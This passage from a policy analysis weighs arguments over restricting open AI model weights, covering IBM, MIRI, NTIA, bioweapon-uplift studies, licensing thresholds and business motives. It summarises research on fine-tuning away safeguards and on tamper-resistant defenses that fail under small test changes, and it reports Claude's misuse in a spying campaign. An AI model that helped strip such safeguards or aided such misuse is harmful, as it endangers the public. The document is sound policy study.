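The Alliance may have avoided the topics of state laws and audits because its members disagree about them, or because it wanted to focus on openness. It asked California for flexible policies that support open research, while IBM wanted Congress to pass a law overriding the states' AI rules.

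On exports, IBM argued that the United States gains influence when developers around the world build on American open models. It suggested limiting the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) that a target country could use together in one data center or region. Such a limit is easier to enforce than a ban on exporting weights already on the internet. It could stop a rival from training a very large model, but it would do less to stop a small group from running a downloaded model, because that takes far fewer chips. Open models can also help rivals catch up. The Center for a New American Security told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train models of similar performance.

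IBM was also more dismissive of the risks than Raghavan had been. He had acknowledged "the reality of the risks", whereas IBM described the risks of open weights as "not well defined or backed by robust, transparent scientific evidence". IBM thought it premature to draw any conclusion about how best to manage them, yet it had already concluded that export controls should not cover weights. Weak evidence is a reason to hesitate before restricting weights, but also before ruling out restrictions. IBM did allow that new ways of regulating foundation models might be justified "at some point".

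In 2023, Montgomery asked Congress to require companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems. In its 2025 letter, IBM instead proposed "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)", although it still supported disclosure rules and a legal definition of prohibited uses. IBM's case for leaving models alone had relied on firm duties for the companies that use them. If those companies can decide for themselves whether to assess a hiring system, regulating uses offers less protection than it would have under Montgomery's proposal.

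## The case for restricting weights, and where the two sides part

Supporters of restrictions start from the fact that a developer cannot take back published weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second recommendation depends on the first, because a government that must act before release has to know what a model will be able to do.

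### The case for restriction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group concerned with humans losing control of advanced AI, gave a fuller version of the argument. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) explains that no method reliably predicts a model's capabilities before training, and that testing afterwards cannot rule a capability out. Users may later find better prompts, connect the model to other software or train it further. An open-weight model that seemed harmless at release may therefore become dangerous later, when nobody can withdraw it.

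MIRI therefore wanted developers to publish weights only when they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm. Testers, including outsiders, would use every feasible enhancement to try to get dangerous help from the model. But MIRI thought nobody yet knew how to test models this thoroughly. If the government applied MIRI's standard strictly, it would have to hold back any sufficiently powerful model until testing improved. MIRI justified this caution by arguing that developers should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

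MIRI did not ask for restrictions on the models of early 2024, which it thought were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it acknowledged that open weights help safety researchers. Its main disagreement with IBM was over the burden of proof. IBM wanted solid evidence of harm before any restriction, while MIRI wanted confidence in a model's safety before its release. When evidence is scarce, IBM would therefore allow a release that MIRI would block.

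MIRI's rule has an advantage when a mistake is permanent. A government that wrongly holds back a safe model can allow its release later, although the benefits in the meantime are lost, but it cannot recall a dangerous model whose weights have been published. However, if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, holding one back gains only the time until the other appears.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) makes a narrower case. The center wanted policy to focus on models that could help someone start a pandemic, and suggested that targeted export controls might be justified in the future. It warned that the biological abilities of existing models were a poor guide to those of later ones.

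One of its examples was Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. For safety, Evo's developers left out of its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Less than a month after the release, someone fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them widely, so the work was no threat. But it showed that users can add what a developer has deliberately left out.

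Open weights also complicate IBM's proposal to control exports of chips but not of models. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, pointed out that a Chinese laboratory without enough chips to train a model can download one instead. His argument became somewhat weaker in 2025, when Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing some of the best open-weight models.

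### NTIA's conclusion and how others quoted it

In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act if the risks of open weights substantially outweighed the benefits. The possible actions included restricting access to models and requiring licenses before release.

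An appendix gives an example in which someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA hoped to anticipate such dangers by monitoring closed models, since open ones tend to catch up. It called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". But it admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and that evidence might emerge only after developers had released the models.

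Supporters of open models were pleased. Axios (2024) named startups, Meta and IBM among the winners. New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed NTIA's broad approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported more cautiously that NTIA saw no need for restrictions "right now".

The AI Alliance quoted NTIA accurately, and its statement included the words "at this time" and the advice to monitor risks and respond to them. It ended the quotation just before the sentence in which NTIA keeps open the option of restricting some weights in the future.

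IBM was less careful. It told the White House in 2025 that, according to NTIA, "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". Although IBM put these words in quotation marks, they do not match the recommendation in NTIA's report, fact sheet, press release or web summary, all of which limit it to the present:

- The report and the web summary, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), both have "at this time".
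- In the fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions "for currently available systems".
- In the press release, NTIA (2024) told the government to "refrain from immediately restricting" weights.

IBM's wording is closest to the fact sheet's, so it may be a loose paraphrase rather than a deliberate cut. Either way, IBM presented a provisional recommendation as a general one.

It is hard to tell how much the public comments influenced NTIA. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 distinct comments, about three quarters of them from individuals, and found that most supported open models. The endnotes of NTIA's report quote dozens of comments, including more than a dozen on marginal risk alone, so her complaint that the report left out the details of these responses is overstated. But NTIA did not explain how it weighed comments that disagreed, so readers cannot tell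 from the report whether IBM's filing or MIRI's changed the outcome.

The commenters were not typical of the public either. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 23 percent of respondents supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47 percent opposed it.

### How much open weights add to the risk

The best-known method for measuring marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. An analyst first defines a specific threat, then describes how much risk exists without open models and what defenses are already in place. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of the risk that open models add and assesses how easily people could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

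Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added. They were more confident about fake sexual images of real people, and judged that open models added substantial risk there. NTIA noted that people make such images with open models of far fewer than 10 billion parameters. Requiring licenses for only the largest models would therefore miss one of the best-documented harms.

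NTIA used a similar test. To justify government restrictions, a new model's risk also had to exceed that of open models already released. But NTIA added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

On biological weapons, IBM cited RAND when it told the White House that leading models gave bad actors no advantages they could not get from simple Google searches. In the experiment behind this claim, which RAND published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked small teams to pose as a group planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two sets of plans were.

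This is a weaker finding than the one IBM reported. An experiment with so few teams can easily miss a real effect, and this one tested models from 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed to a similar study by OpenAI, in which experts with access to GPT-4 did better on all five measures, though not by a statistically significant amount. In fairness to IBM, NTIA had also written that no current model offered an advantage over information on the internet, but it was describing the models of mid-2024 and warned that later ones might differ.

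Later models raised more concern. On February 25, 2025, three days before the date on IBM's letter, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would provide such help. RAND also published a more pessimistic assessment that year, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey. One of the three models they examined was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

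These warnings are about what AI adds to existing tools, and mostly concern closed models. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an open release would add by training gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly better than existing open models. This was close to the test MIRI had asked for, and the results supported the release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a series of slight improvements can add up.

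Some of the clearest evidence on hacking comes from a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the misuse, but because the attackers were using Anthropic's service, the company could detect them, ban their accounts and warn the targets. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen them. This loss of detection is part of the marginal risk of open weights, and an experiment like RAND's does not measure it.

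By 2026, the US government was reviewing leading models for national-security risks, which would make little sense if those models still offered nothing beyond a web search. How soon such risks reach open models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. In 2024, MIRI estimated the lag at about two years, and the Center for AI Policy told NTIA it was about a year and a half. The lag then shrank, although Withers had thought it might grow as training became more expensive and developers more secretive. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that it averaged about three months.

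The shorter lag between closed and open models supports arguments on both sides. It leaves a government very little time to notice a danger in a closed model and write a rule before an open model catches up, which is a reason to prepare restrictions early. But it also means that restricting American developers alone would delay the danger only briefly, since Chinese companies publish models of similar ability. NTIA made the same point about any country that can build such models and does not restrict them.

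### Rules on use after a release

IBM's rules for companies that deploy AI do little about a person who runs a downloaded model in secret. NTIA offered a better defense of not restricting weights, arguing that in many cases the most effective way to reduce a risk is to intervene somewhere other than the model. A government can restrict the materials needed for a weapon, and email companies can improve their filters against phishing. Such measures work whichever model the attacker uses, including one from abroad.

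They work better for some threats than for others. Building a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as information, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that machines, including some that researchers can rent remotely, are taking over more laboratory work. Someone who breaks into computer systems needs no restricted materials.

Developers could also make open models harder to misuse. IBM cited "self-destructing models", a technique that Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2022. During training, their method simulates someone retraining the model for an unwanted task and adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. They tested it on a small BERT-style language model that was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies, but not their gender. The method largely prevented the model from being retrained to identify gender,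 without making it worse at identifying professions.

IBM said this research was possible only because the researchers had open weights for "cutting-edge models". The original BERT dates from 2018, so the experiment is stronger evidence that open weights help researchers than that researchers need the weights of the most advanced models. MIRI also called the technique promising, but noted that developers have to specify in advance which tasks to block and that the technique does not make a model safe if the model already has a dangerous ability.

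Later work has had mixed results. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards for larger models survived hundreds of steps of further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested that defense and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make the defenses fail.

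*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, instead removed dangerous biological material from the training data. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The Evo case suggests that a skilled user with the right data may also be able to restore what a developer has removed. Filtering is therefore more useful against novices than against a well-funded laboratory.

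A developer has to build in these protections before releasing the weights. A law requiring them would regulate the model itself, which goes against IBM's principle of regulating only uses. Such a law would not have to involve a license, though.

### Whom a license would burden

The burden of licensing depends mainly on where the government sets the compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it.

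The table applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B and to H-Small, the largest language model in the Granite 4.0 family, which IBM released in October 2025. H-Small has 32 billion parameters but uses only about 9 billion for each token, so its estimate is based on the smaller number.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
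|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 9 billion | 22 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

A license required for training above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have applied to Meta's model but not to IBM's Granite. Granite's training compute comes to only 4.2 × 10^24 operations, even if all 32 billion of its parameters are counted. Neither model would have needed a license at 10^26, the threshold in Biden's order.

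A struggling startup could not afford to train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time, which would cost some $62 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A $5 million license, the figure in the earlier example, would add about 8 percent to that cost. A high threshold also need not burden people who adapt such models. Under the EU's one-third guideline, someone altering Llama 3.1 405B becomes a provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, ten times the estimate for Granite's entire training.

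IBM's objection is stronger if licensing is meant to cover every dangerous model. Evo has only 7 billion parameters, and NTIA noted that some biological design tools have just hundreds of millions. To cover them, the government would need a much lower threshold or a test of biological ability. Many of the developers needing a license would then be universities and small laboratories. IBM says licensing would hurt these developers, but they also make some of the models that most worry biosecurity experts.

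### Business interests

IBM warns that large companies could capture a licensing agency. Critics of IBM and Meta reply that talk of openness also serves business interests. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that large companies use claims about openness to influence policy and strengthen their position. Some commentators quoted by NTIA similarly said that open-source software lets a company set technical standards while benefiting from outside contributors' unpaid work.

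IBM has a commercial reason to support open models. It sells consulting and software for running AI, and customers have more money for these if the models are free. It also offers Llama through watsonx, so a license that applied only to Meta could still affect IBM's business. Meta's commitment to open models proved conditional. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". About two months later, IBM released Granite 4.0 under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows people to use, modify and redistribute it.

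OpenAI and Microsoft had a comparable interest in licensing, because they sold access to closed models and could afford to comply. But the Center for AI Policy, MIRI and the Johns Hopkins center had no models to sell, and neither did the Open Technology Institute on the other side. The arguments for and against restrictions therefore do not depend on the motives of the companies that make them. IBM's warning about regulatory capture does not depend on those motives either, because even an agency whose founders had nothing to gain would rely on the companies' experts.
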